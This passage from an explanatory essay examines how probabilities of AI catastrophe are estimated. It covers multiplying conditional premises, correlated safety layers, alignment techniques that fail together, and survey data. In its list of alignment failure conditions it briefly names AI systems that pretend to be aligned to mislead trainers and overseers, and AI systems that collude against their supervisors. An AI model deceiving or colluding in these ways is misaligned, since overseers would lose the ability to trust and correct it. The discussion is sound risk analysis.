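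If the figures are conditional, some of them are very optimistic. The third stage gives better methods a 70% chance in a world where ordinary training has already failed, the same chance that ordinary training had. But that failure may be evidence that alignment is hard in general. If the 70% fell to 40%, the total would double to 5.2%. If the chance of a shutdown also fell from 60% to 40%, because dangerous systems are probably hard to catch in a world where two approaches to alignment have failed, the total would be 7.8%. The five-stage form is compatible with all of these totals and gives no reason to prefer the lowest.

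### Four safety layers

Cappelen and colleagues call the success of each safety layer a "survival story". Doom requires all four layers (the scientific barrier, the ban, alignment and oversight) to fail, so the model is conjunctive, although having four stories may make it sound disjunctive.

They compare the situation to a series of coin tosses. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives and the tossing stops. If it lands tails, humanity has to toss the second coin, and so on. Four tails in a row mean destruction. The coins may be biased, and what matters about each one is the chance of tails *if anyone has to toss it*. In the same way, Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely each layer is to work on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. They give five sets of answers:

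| | Scientific barrier | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also consider someone who puts every layer between 5% and 25%. That person's probability of doom lies between 32% and 81%. (Their preprint gives 24% for the lower end, but that would need layers that work 30% of the time.)

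The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the optimist's, although their probabilities that each layer works differ by a factor of only nine. The preprint mistakenly applies the factor of 6,561 to survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.

None of these rows is meant as a forecast. Cappelen and colleagues use them to argue that the risk is probably at least 5%, and that anyone who disagrees must be very confident in particular layers. Suppose the scientific barrier and a ban together have an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the risk of doom below 5%, alignment and oversight must then have more than a 75% chance of saving it in the remaining cases. This arithmetic is correct whether or not the layers are independent. Whether 75% is too high to expect depends on how strong the objections to alignment and oversight are.

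Correlation matters when choosing the figures. Cappelen and colleagues first say that each layer faces challenges "structurally independent" of those facing the others, but later concede that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap to some extent. Both kinds of safety technique depend on fallible bottlenecks, such as the people who write vital code. And if AI systems are in conflict with humanity over resources and control, they are harder both to align and to supervise. Given that overlap, the estimated chance that oversight succeeds should be lower after alignment has failed than before.

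### Whether four layers are really four

Grossi accepts the formula but objects to the figures people are likely to put into it. Cappelen and colleagues compared the layers to two companies that might each send a boat to someone stranded on an island. In Grossi's version, the second company sends a boat only if it picks up the castaway's SOS or learns where to go from the first company's boat. If the first company sends nothing, only the SOS can bring the second boat, so it is less likely to come than the castaway first thought.

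Oversight may depend on alignment in the same way. People will probably use AI to watch over other AI, and this works only if the AI doing the watching is aligned. Grossi therefore divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives the two kinds equal weight. When alignment fails, the first kind is no longer available, and the chance that oversight works drops from 50% to 25%. The moderate optimist's probability of doom rises from 6.25% to

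0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

Grossi describes this as an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. Another refinement treats a ban as a third, cruder method of oversight, which must also have failed by this point. That leaves only one of three kinds, so oversight works a sixth of the time and the probability of doom rises to 10.4%.

This correction seems to go in the right direction for anyone who reached 50% by thinking about oversight in general, because they used a marginal probability where the formula needs a conditional one. But Cappelen and colleagues could answer that their 50% already assumes that alignment has failed. They picked the number only as an illustration, so there is no way to tell whether it does.

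The size of the correction is much less certain, because it depends on how many kinds of oversight one chooses to list. With ten equally weighted kinds, two of which rely on an earlier layer, the chance that oversight works would fall only to 40%, and doom would be 7.5%. Grossi acknowledges that the principle of giving equal weight to possibilities one can't tell apart is controversial.

The assumptions are also inconsistent. Grossi supposes that if AI is aligned, AI-based oversight is certain to work. Alignment has a 50% chance, so AI-based oversight works 50% of the time. If that is only half of all successful oversight, other methods must succeed in the remaining 50% of cases, so oversight would never fail and the probability of doom would be zero. The figure of 9.4% would follow if Grossi had instead made the weaker assumption, which isn't unreasonable, that aligned AI makes oversight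 reliable only half the time while the other methods work 25% of the time whether or not alignment succeeds.

Grossi claims that a model with four layers may really have only two. If each layer works half the time and the layers are independent, the risk is 6.25% with four layers, 12.5% with three and 25% with two. Grossi's own results of 9.4% and 10.4% are therefore equivalent to losing somewhat more than half a layer. Losing two layers would quadruple the risk. It would require something as drastic as oversight failing whenever alignment does and a ban failing whenever the scientific barrier does, and nothing in the argument about AI-based oversight comes close to showing that.

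Another kind of dependence comes from how people respond to danger. Grossi imagines that a frightening accident leads to a ban, research money dries up, and a powerful AI emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. The people who have to control it have only outdated methods, because they stopped working on AI. The failed ban has therefore made oversight less likely to work, but the formula includes this effect only if someone considers it when estimating the last layer. Harms, however, hopes that a temporary ban would give alignment research time to catch up, so it isn't obvious which way a failed ban should move the estimate for oversight.

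### Layers and routes that an author overlooks

Dung objects that humanity may also be able to survive in some way outside the four layers, in which case Cappelen and colleagues' method overestimates the risk. Dung's example is a world with many superhumanly intelligent systems, where no single one can take over because the others would stop it. Dung concludes that an estimate from survival stories is an upper bound, that an estimate like Carlsmith's is a lower bound, and that the two should be combined into a range.

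Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle and are willing to add a fifth survival story, but they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their estimate to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. Because the list may be incomplete, the guess is strictly an upper bound on the chance that the friend comes, but it would be strange if the real reason for staying away were not on the list. The comparison gives limited reassurance, because people know from long experience why their friends miss parties, and nobody has experience of surviving superhuman AI.

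Grossi points out that one extra layer with a 50% chance of working would halve the moderate optimist's 6.25%, and four would reduce it to 0.39%. Grossi also argues that no number for the unknown layers can be justified. But the 0.39% figure requires each new layer to work half the time after everything else has failed. Cappelen and colleagues describe the fifth story as one in which aligned systems hold back the misaligned ones. If so, it depends partly on alignment and would add less than a full layer. Dung's version doesn't have this problem, because the rivals may all be misaligned.

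The labels "upper bound" and "lower bound" are also too strong, because they account only for an author's list being incomplete and assume that every probability on it is right. In the four-layer model, an overlooked layer makes the estimate too high, while overlooked correlation between failures makes it too low, so the true risk could be higher or lower than the estimate. In Carlsmith's chain, overlooked routes and overlooked positive correlation both make the estimate too low. "Lower bound" is therefore a somewhat safer label than "upper bound", although the estimate can still be too high if the author is too pessimistic about individual premises.

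Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% cover different periods and outcomes, and the 6.25% is only an illustration, so the two figures can't be treated as the ends of a range.

### Alignment techniques that fail together

The alignment layer can itself consist of several techniques applied to the same system. Companies increasingly describe their approach to safety as *defense in depth*, which means relying on several imperfect protections instead of a single perfect one. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this approach depends on the protections failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently. If they always fail together, the risk is 10%, which is ten times the risk from a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

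Correlation far short of perfect can remove most of the benefit of using several techniques. Suppose each of ten techniques has a 10% chance of failing, and one in ten of each technique's failures comes from a cause that disables all ten. In the beta-factor model that nuclear engineers use, the chance that all ten fail is then about 0.1 × 10%, or 1%, the same as for two techniques that fail independently.

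Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven general conditions could make each of them fail. These conditions are:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, for example by accepting a weaker system.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
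- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against the people who supervise them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalization:** good behavior in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | What could make it fail |
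|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate a model's outputs | Everything except cost and collusion |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the outputs, following written principles | Everything except cost |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Everything except cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Everything except deception; cost is unclear |
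| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalization |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions but has no goals of its own | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | Cost, generalization |

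The first three techniques require the fewest resources, but five of the seven conditions could defeat all of them. Dung and Mai attribute this shared weakness to the standard training process that all three rely on. Using them together therefore adds less safety than one might expect from three techniques. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because poor generalization is the only one of the seven conditions that threatens both. But developers have not yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

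All this comes from reasoning about the techniques rather than from measured failures, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. Some entries in their table are debatable even by their own account. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

The number of shared conditions also does not measure correlation. Two techniques that share five very unlikely conditions may fail together less often than two that share a single likely one. And a shared condition produces correlation only while people are unsure whether it holds. If everyone knew that judging AI work was as hard as doing it, they would already give each of the first four techniques a low chance of success, and this condition would give them no further reason to doubt the others when one failed.

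Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances over a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances. If the existing technique fails 10% of the time, adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% risk that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2% risk.

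Dung and Mai look only at the alignment layer and leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, so they don't estimate how often alignment and oversight would fail together. But some of their conditions matter for both. For example, a system that has learned to pretend to be aligned can mislead the people who train it and, later, the people who oversee it.

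## Whether multiplying premises leaves correlation out

Carlsmith, Bentham's Bulldog, and Cappelen and colleagues all multiply conditional probabilities, which doesn't require the premises to be independent. People often object that estimates like Carlsmith's assume independence, but that objection doesn't apply to these estimates. A stronger version is that people write "given the earlier premises" next to a number without really supposing that those premises came true, so their conditional probabilities stay too close to the marginal ones.

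The evidence is easy to misread because "correlation" can refer to events, answers or errors. *Events* are correlated in a person's beliefs if learning that one has happened would change their probability for another. *Answers* are correlated if forecasters who give a high figure for one premise tend to give a high figure for another. *Errors* are correlated if someone whose figure for one premise is too low is likely to be too low on another.

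Forecasters can think two events are correlated without their answers being correlated, and the reverse is also possible. If a hundred people all give 50% to A, 50% to B, and 90% to B if A is true, they all think the events are strongly correlated, but their answers can't be correlated, because the answers don't vary. If one forecaster gives 20% to both A and B, another gives 80% to both, and each regards A and B as independent, their answers are perfectly correlated, although neither thinks the events are.

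### The chain rule

The rule for two events extends to any number of them. Treat "A and B" as a single event, apply the rule again to add C, and then do the same for D:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

This is the *chain rule*, which is exact however the events are related. It gave the correct 26% for the three events in the example of a good and a bad world. The calculation assumes independence only if someone replaces a later conditional probability, such as the 76.5% for the third event, with that event's marginal probability of 50%.

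A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, coined "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the belief that the chain rule is false. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have identified a real problem, but that many readers remember only the name "multiple stage fallacy" and conclude that using several stages is itself the mistake.

Another LessWrong comment gives an example of what goes wrong. A jar holds jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with equal chances. The probability that 100 beans drawn from it are all blue is 1/3, because the first bean has a 1/3 chance of being blue and, if it is, each of the other 99 is blue with probability 1. Multiplying 1/3 by itself 100 times instead gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

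If the jar instead holds equal numbers of each color, and someone puts each bean back before drawing the next, 1/3 is the right factor every time and the tiny product is correct. So to tell whether 1/3 is too low for the later draws, one has to know what is in the jar as well as the list of factors.

A less extreme jar shows how easy it is to update too little. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that all the beans are the same color, and otherwise the colors are evenly mixed. These are the probabilities that the next bean is blue if every earlier one was:

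| Draw | Probability of blue |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 6 | 93% |

The chance of ten blue beans in a row is 3.3%, about 2,000 times what it would be if the draws were independent, even though the second figure is barely higher than the first. Someone who correctly raised the second figure to 40% but used 40% for the other eight draws too would get only 0.009%. Each later conditional probability has to account for every earlier step, not just the previous one.

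### The three parts of the multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky divides the multiple-stage fallacy into three problems. The blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2016) quotes all three in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* before answering them.

The first is updating too little, which is his main complaint about Silver's forecast. Even people who know they need conditional probabilities may not update enough, because imagining that a candidate has won four stages changes their view less than seeing it happen would.

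The second is neglected alternatives, since there may be ways to reach a stage without everything on the list happening. The chain rule gives the probability that A, B and C all happen. To get the total probability of C, one has to add the cases in which C happens but A or B doesn't, even if the three events are independent.

The third is that people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable. Yudkowsky adds that a skeptic with a motive will be tempted to list more stages. For example, suppose a claim deserves a probability of 90%, and someone splits it into 24 parts that must all hold. Even if they give each part 95%, the product is only 29%. To reach 90%, each part would need about 99.6%.

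A forecaster can set a conditional probability too low by updating too little on the earlier premises or by habitually giving middling numbers. Only the first error concerns correlation, but the two are hard to distinguish in practice. If a forecaster gives 80% to a premise that deserves 95%, they may have ignored the earlier premises, or 95% may have felt too confident. Thinking harder about how the premises are related helps only with the first error.

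Middling numbers can also make an estimate too high. Someone who dislikes extreme probabilities may assign 10% to a stage that should get 1%. Harms gives an example in which this habit exaggerates the danger of AI. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Someone with no particular knowledge of 2093 might find a 99% chance of surviving that year reasonable. But a 99% chance of surviving each year implies a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century.

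### Two replies to the charge

Yudkowsky gave jefftk's cryonics estimate as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. To estimate the chance that someone frozen after death would eventually be revived, jefftk listed many things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding them.

jefftk replies that the figures were conditional from the start, as a footnote explained. For example, if society collapses, the company storing the bodies will probably collapse too. The figure for the company was therefore the chance that it goes out of business although society survives. As for alternatives, Kaufman expected revival to mean scanning the brain and running it as a computer simulation. He thought physical revival had less than a 0.1% chance, so leaving it out hardly mattered. He admits that an early version had so many categories for "other" problems that together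 they gave a 75% chance of failure, and says he later fixed this. He also denies being a motivated skeptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the estimate had been high enough.

He concedes that it is very hard to imagine that earlier stages have happened and fully account for how surprising that would be. He had tried to do so. For instance, he thought the cost of running a simulated person was unlikely to be an obstacle, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computing. This is the right kind of adjustment, but it may not have been large enough.

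In defense of the method, jefftk points to *conversion funnels*, in which a business estimates how many people will complete a process by estimating the share who get through each step. He says these estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate directly. This is evidence that multiplying stages can work. But forecasters of AI catastrophe have to imagine the conditional probabilities, which a business can often measure by counting what share of the people who reached one step went on to the next.

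Bentham's Bulldog also says that the figures behind the 2.6% estimate are conditional, and contrasts that estimate with Silver's. In Silver's case, a candidate who has passed three stages will very likely pass the rest. But even if AI systems are misaligned and give no warning, the blogger argues, it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies. The blogger adds that people also make the opposite mistake of accepting an argument with many steps without multiplying the chances that each step holds.

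Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but thinks that people can state conditions without applying them to their estimates. For example, he says that the blogger's case for better alignment methods mostly repeats the case for ordinary training, apart from the hope that AI will help with the research. If so, those reasons have already proved insufficient by the time better methods are needed, and the blogger shouldn't give both stages 70%.

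Harms's other complaint is about the last stage, where the blogger gives a 20% chance that advanced AI can't defeat humanity, partly because the AI might need to run experiments that people would notice. Harms objects that this stage already assumes that no warning has led people to stop the AI. He is partly right, but people might notice the experiments and interfere with them without managing to ban AI worldwide. Reducing the 20% to 10% would also raise the total only from 2.6% to 2.9%.

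Harms then makes the same kind of argument. The blogger had given a 60% chance that people would catch dangerous systems, shut them down and ban them. Harms splits this into five requirements: the AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to unite against it, they have to win, and they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. If each has an 80% chance, he says, the combined probability is only about one in three. He is deliberately using the blogger's own method against the 60% estimate, but his calculation has the same weakness. People who have united against a dangerous AI and defeated it are probably more willing than most to ban the technology. With conditional probabilities of 80, 85, 90, 90 and 95%, the combined probability would be 52%, not far from the blogger's 60%.

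He recommends replacing the five stages with two: humanity might not build superintelligence, and if it does, things might turn out fine. This avoids conditioning on several failures in a row. But someone who estimates the second stage directly still has to consider how the different ways things could turn out fine are related, even though the two-stage version doesn't require them to write that down.

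### Why conditioning is difficult

The LessWrong post *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that neglected alternatives matter less than people think, and that the main problem is underestimating how strongly the premises are related. Five premises can be true or false in 32 combinations, but according to the post, catastrophe is fairly unlikely in most of those where a premise is false. The main exception is when the premise that alignment is hard is false, because humanity could still lose control to a large network of individually aligned AI systems.

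The post gives two reasons why conditional probabilities come out too low. One is that forecasters use the same general beliefs at several stages. For example, someone who thinks society is bad at resisting strong incentives will expect developers both to build powerful AI and to deploy it unsafely. Someone who thinks technology tends to advance in sudden jumps may expect alignment to be hard and a takeover to be fast. A skeptic who supposes for the sake of argument that developers have built a dangerous system may easily change that one fact and keep the general beliefs that made it look unlikely.

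The commenter who coined "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" gives a more practical example. Suppose a team of AI developers fails to anticipate three problems in a row and fixes each one only after it appears. That record should make people doubt that the team will anticipate the fourth. If the team had prevented the first three, the same reasoning would make people more confident.

The other reason in *Multiple stages of fallacy* is that forecasters usually make these estimates because they disagree with somebody. Each stage that happens is then evidence for the other person's worldview, including the parts that the forecaster doesn't understand. The post compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for the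 bets were unrelated.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a skeptic and a critic both regard four steps as independent, but the skeptic gives each step a 30% chance and the critic gives each a 90% chance. The skeptic is 80% confident in their own estimates and 20% confident in the critic's.

| Steps that have happened | Confidence in the critic | Probability of the next step |
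|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 42% |
| One | 43% | 56% |
| Two | 69% | 72% |
| Three | 87% | 82% |

Multiplying the last column gives a 14% chance that all four steps happen. Using 42% for every step gives 3%, and a skeptic who ignores the critic altogether gets 0.8%. The effect also applies to someone who is 80% confident in the critic. They should put the chance of all four steps at 53%, compared with 37% from multiplying the marginal probabilities.

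The post also cites a theorem about *logical inductors*, which are idealized reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. Suppose a reasonably fast algorithm produces an endless list of statements that are consistent with the reasoner's theory. If the reasoner supposes that the first n statements are true, its probability for the next one approaches 100% as n grows. So an ideal reasoner learns to trust a source that keeps being right, even without understanding it. But the theorem only describes what happens in the limit. It doesn't show how much to trust the source after four or five statements, and arguments about AI usually have no more premises than that.

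### When errors are correlated

Forecasters who worry about their own errors can use the same method without a critic. Suppose someone gives each of three premises 50%, but suspects that the right figure is either 30% or 70% for all three. If the first premise is true, the 70% figure becomes more likely. The conditional probabilities should therefore be 50%, 58% and about 64%, and their product is 18.5%, compared with 12.5% if the premises were independent.

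This increase comes from suspecting that the forecaster's errors all run in the same direction, which could equally be too low or too high. Six conditional probabilities that are each too low by a fifth give a product about a quarter of what it should be, while six that are each too high by a fifth give one about three times what it should be. Correlated errors therefore make a long chain less reliable, but concluding that its product is too low requires a separate reason to think that its figures are too low.

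### The answers of Carlsmith's reviewers

The 2023 post *Multiple stages of fallacy* illustrates its claim with data from about ten reviewers of Carlsmith's report, who gave their own probabilities for his six premises. The post converts each probability p to its *logit*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which spreads out figures close to 0 and 1. It then calculates the correlation across reviewers for each of the 15 pairs of premises, and reports that 13 of the correlations were positive.

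If the 15 correlations were independent and each equally likely to be positive or negative, at least 13 would be positive only about 0.4% of the time. The post's author gives this figure but says readers should place almost no trust in it. The correlations aren't independent, because they all come from the same six sets of answers. The figure is also the probability of the data under chance, which differs from the probability that chance explains the data. The author also admits wondering whether the post would have included the result if it had pointed the other way.

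The way the author prepared the data is also a problem. Soares, one of the reviewers, gave combined figures for some groups of premises. The author split one figure of 95% equally between two premises (about 97.5% each) and another equally among three (about 98.3% each). The author also left out one anonymous reviewer. In a group this small, a single reviewer with five very high answers can raise many of the correlations, especially on a scale that spreads out extreme figures. A fairer test would shuffle the answers to each premise among the reviewers many times and count how often 13 or more correlations were positive, though even that wouldn't remove the effect of splitting one answer into several.

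If the pattern is real, as it may well be, it shows that some reviewers are generally more pessimistic than others. It doesn't show that any of them left correlation out, because they were giving *conditional* probabilities. A pessimist and an optimist can both apply the chain rule perfectly and still produce correlated answers. Researchers could test whether people condition too little by asking the same people for marginal and conditional probabilities, or by scoring conditional forecasts on other subjects once the conditions have come true. The post's author has often seen people claim that multiplied estimates are too low in practice, but has found no good evidence for it.

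The reviewers' answers are more useful as support for the calculation with the skeptic and the critic. If people who think one premise is more likely also tend to think the others are more likely, then learning that one premise is true is a reason to give more weight to the pessimists' views on the rest.

### A survey of 42 people

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable funder, ran an essay contest about AI risk. One entrant surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that they had no 2070 deadline and separated AI that is out of control from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe.

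The entrant then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, the entrant took the answer to each question from a respondent separately chosen at random, then multiplied the answers. The risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe was below 3% in about half of these forecasts. The entrant concluded that the real risk was more likely than not below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

Critics in the comments objected that the method breaks up each person's answers. Somebody who is optimistic about one step may be optimistic about all of them, but an artificial forecast mixes that person's answers with a pessimist's. The entrant called this the strongest argument against the method. The survey showed more correlation between answers than chance would produce, more of it positive than negative, and mostly involving the question about alignment. To measure the effect, the entrant multiplied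 each respondent's own answers and compared the results:

| | Simple mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer drawn separately | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |

For two steps, the reason for the difference in simple means is a formula much like the one for two events. Write p and q for a respondent's answers to two questions:

average of (p × q) = (average of p) × (average of q) + covariance of p and q

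If one respondent answers 20% to both questions and another answers 80% to both, their products are 4% and 64%, which average 34%. But the average answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. Drawing the answers separately also gives 25%, because it makes the covariance zero. With six steps the formula has more terms, but positively correlated answers usually still make the average of the products higher than the product of the averages.

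The entrant concluded that correlation might be lowering the result by about half. The simple mean of the separate draws is 45% lower than the mean of the respondents' own products. Some of the gap may come from missing answers, which the two methods handle differently. A few respondents could also account for much of it. In a group of 42, one respondent whose answers multiply to 90% adds about two percentage points to the simple mean.

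The geometric mean of odds changes less. Calculating it means converting each forecast's probability into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the odds of all n forecasts, taking the nth root, and converting the result back into a probability. In one commenter's example, one person gives 10% to each of six steps and another gives 99% to each. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, with a simple mean of 47% and a geometric mean of 0.4%. Drawing the answer to each step separately reduces the simple mean to 2.6%, but the geometric mean only to 0.1%. The geometric mean of odds depends somewhat on how the answers are grouped, while a geometric mean of the probabilities themselves wouldn't change at all because it multiplies the same answers together in any grouping.

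The choice of average therefore matters more here than the correlation. Keeping each person's answers together raises the simple mean by a factor of 1.8, but replacing the simple mean with the geometric mean lowers the estimate by a factor of six or seven. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean for combining opinions because it treats 99.99% as much more confident than 99%, and because it did better than the simple mean in two large comparisons. But it is the wrong average for someone who thinks one of several models is true and doesn't know which. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the probability of catastrophe is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%.

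Whether to keep each respondent's answers together depends on how one thinks respondents go wrong. If one of them is right about everything, and each is equally likely to be that person, the correct method is to multiply each respondent's answers together and average the products, which gives 17.3%. If each is right about some steps and wrong about others for unrelated reasons, it makes more sense to draw the answers to each step separately, which gives 9.6%. Respondents probably fall between these two cases, since people have general outlooks but also know more about some questions than others.

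In both cases, the answers do not show that the respondents themselves consider the events correlated. In the earlier example, the first forecaster gives each premise 20%, the second gives each 80%, and both regard the premises as independent. A reader who trusts them equally should give each premise 50% and both together 34%, so the premises are correlated in the reader's beliefs. That correlation comes from not knowing whom to trust. If the reader became convinced that the first forecaster was right, the correlation would disappear, and the probability of both premises would be 20% × 20%, or 4%.

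## Arguments in which any one failure is enough

In the model that Soares published in July 2022, humanity survives only if a long list of things all go right, so any one failure is enough for ruin. In a model with four safety layers, by contrast, humanity survives if any one layer works. Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, counting misaligned AI but not misuse. He thinks survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right, although people had told him that his view made catastrophe sound as if it required an improbable series of mistakes.

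His list has about fifteen requirements in three groups. The first group concerns the world. There must be a realistic way to use early artificial general intelligence (AGI) to prevent the world's destruction, a leading developer must know and accept that plan and have enough time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way. The second group concerns research. People must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. The third group concerns the developer's organization, which must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, recognize warning signs and keep its technology from leaking.

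Soares gives no probability for any single requirement, so he didn't get his 90% by multiplying. But multiplying could produce that figure if, for example, there were fifteen independent requirements with an 86% chance each, since all fifteen would hold only about 10% of the time.

He calls the list a toy model and admits that some of the requirements trade off against each other. A very good technical solution, for example, might make it less important how well the developer is run. Where one requirement can stand in for another, failing one of them need not lead to catastrophe. Other items on the list may add very little risk. One critic, whose forum post treats each AI project as a separate route to catastrophe, puts the probability that a workable plan exists above 95% if the other requirements hold. The critic also thinks that developers already met another requirement, having people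 whose alignment research fed into their systems.

### Ten requirements and one common cause

Soares expects readers to object that he is making the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, by multiplying the chances of things that must go *right*. He agrees that these things are correlated. Humanity's ability to solve one problem would be evidence that it can solve the others, so the probability of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities.

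The difference can be very large. Suppose survival has ten requirements, each with an 80% chance. If they are independent, humanity survives 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. Now suppose the world is equally likely to be competent, in which case each requirement has a 98% chance, or incompetent, in which case each has a 62% chance. Each requirement still has an 80% chance overall, but survival is now

0.5 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.62¹⁰ = 0.5 × 81.7% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 41%

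The probability of ruin falls from 89% to 59%, and nobody has become more optimistic about any single requirement. A longer list makes the two calculations diverge further:

| Requirements | Survival if independent | Survival with two worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 11% | 41% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 33% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 18% |

Soares says that listing more problems cannot push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. This is exactly right if a competent humanity would be certain to solve every problem. In the table, a competent humanity solves each problem only 98% of the time, so the chance of survival keeps falling as the list grows, but much more slowly than if success on each problem were independent.

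With ten requirements and these two worlds, the probability of ruin stays above 90% only if the competent world has a probability below about 11%. Each requirement then has at most a 66% chance of being met. Someone who gives each requirement an 80% chance therefore can't also put the probability of ruin at 90%, unless they think the requirements are much less correlated than this.

Soares writes that the single variable that could defeat his whole argument is whether humanity will rapidly become much more competent about AGI than it appears to be about everything else. His main evidence that it won't is the COVID-19 pandemic, during which, he says, the US government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He concludes that a frightening AI accident probably wouldn't make people act sensibly either.

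Evidence like this can restore a high estimate of catastrophe. Suppose the pandemic is an eleventh task, which a competent world handles well 98% of the time and an incompetent one 62% of the time. One failure then lowers the probability that the world is competent from 50% to 5%, and the probability of survival from 41% to 5%. But most of that drop comes from assuming that a competent world almost never fails. If a world that could handle AGI would still have mishandled a pandemic 20% of the time, the probability of a competent world falls only to 34%, and survival to 29%. The pandemic was also a mixed result, since companies and governments produced effective vaccines within a year. Soares may be right about competence, but his list of requirements can't show that he is, and one government's handling of one disease is fairly weak evidence about how a few AI companies will behave.

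In *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), his colleagues have since made the narrower claim that extinction is the default outcome *if governments do not intervene* to halt development. That condition excludes one of the main ways humanity could turn out to be competent. It makes a very high estimate easier to defend, but the estimate no longer covers cases where governments do act.

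### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy", which makes an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen, giving each a slightly inflated probability, and adding them up. Suppose twenty mutually exclusive routes to some disaster deserve 0.5% each, for a total of 10%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go below 2% for any route will arrive at 40%. The post's author rarely sees anyone do this explicitly. More often, people just say that the case for an event "is disjunctive" and leave readers to inflate the probability themselves.

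That mistake has nothing to do with correlation. The routes in the post can't happen together, so adding their probabilities is correct and only the individual figures are wrong. Soares's failures can overlap, which allows two further errors. Adding the probabilities of ten failures at 20% each gives 200%, because the sum counts every overlap more than once. Treating the failures as independent gives 89%, which is possible but still too high if they share a cause.

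In a dialogue on LessWrong, a pessimist argues that AI systems that behave well while they are weaker than people will be lethal once they are stronger. Even if two dozen things change between the two periods and researchers anticipate 18 of them, the pessimist says, some of their solutions will fail on the first try, and nobody will have prepared for the other six changes. An optimist asks whether this is just another multiple-stage fallacy. If the changes are independent and each has a 95% chance of going well, all 24 go well only 29% of the time.

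But 95% might be a good figure for each change. Suppose there is a 90% chance that training has given the AI values that carry over well to new situations. If it has, each change goes well 99.9% of the time, and if it hasn't, each goes well only half the time. Each change still has about a 95% chance of going well overall, but the chance that all 24 go well is 88%. An optimist can therefore expect all 24 to go well without being extremely confident about each one taken alone, as long as they think one general fact about the AI decides most of them.

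The optimist gives the example of image generators, which had to learn what hands look like, what birds look like, and which colors go together. Someone could have argued that they would never work because they had to learn all these things. The models did learn them, and the problems turned out not to be independent. A commenter replies that nobody solved them on the first attempt. Early image generators were terrible, developers improved them gradually, and a bad picture harmed no one. The example supports the optimist on correlation, but it doesn't show that a single attempt at aligning a very powerful system would succeed.

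### What can be said for the disjunctive view

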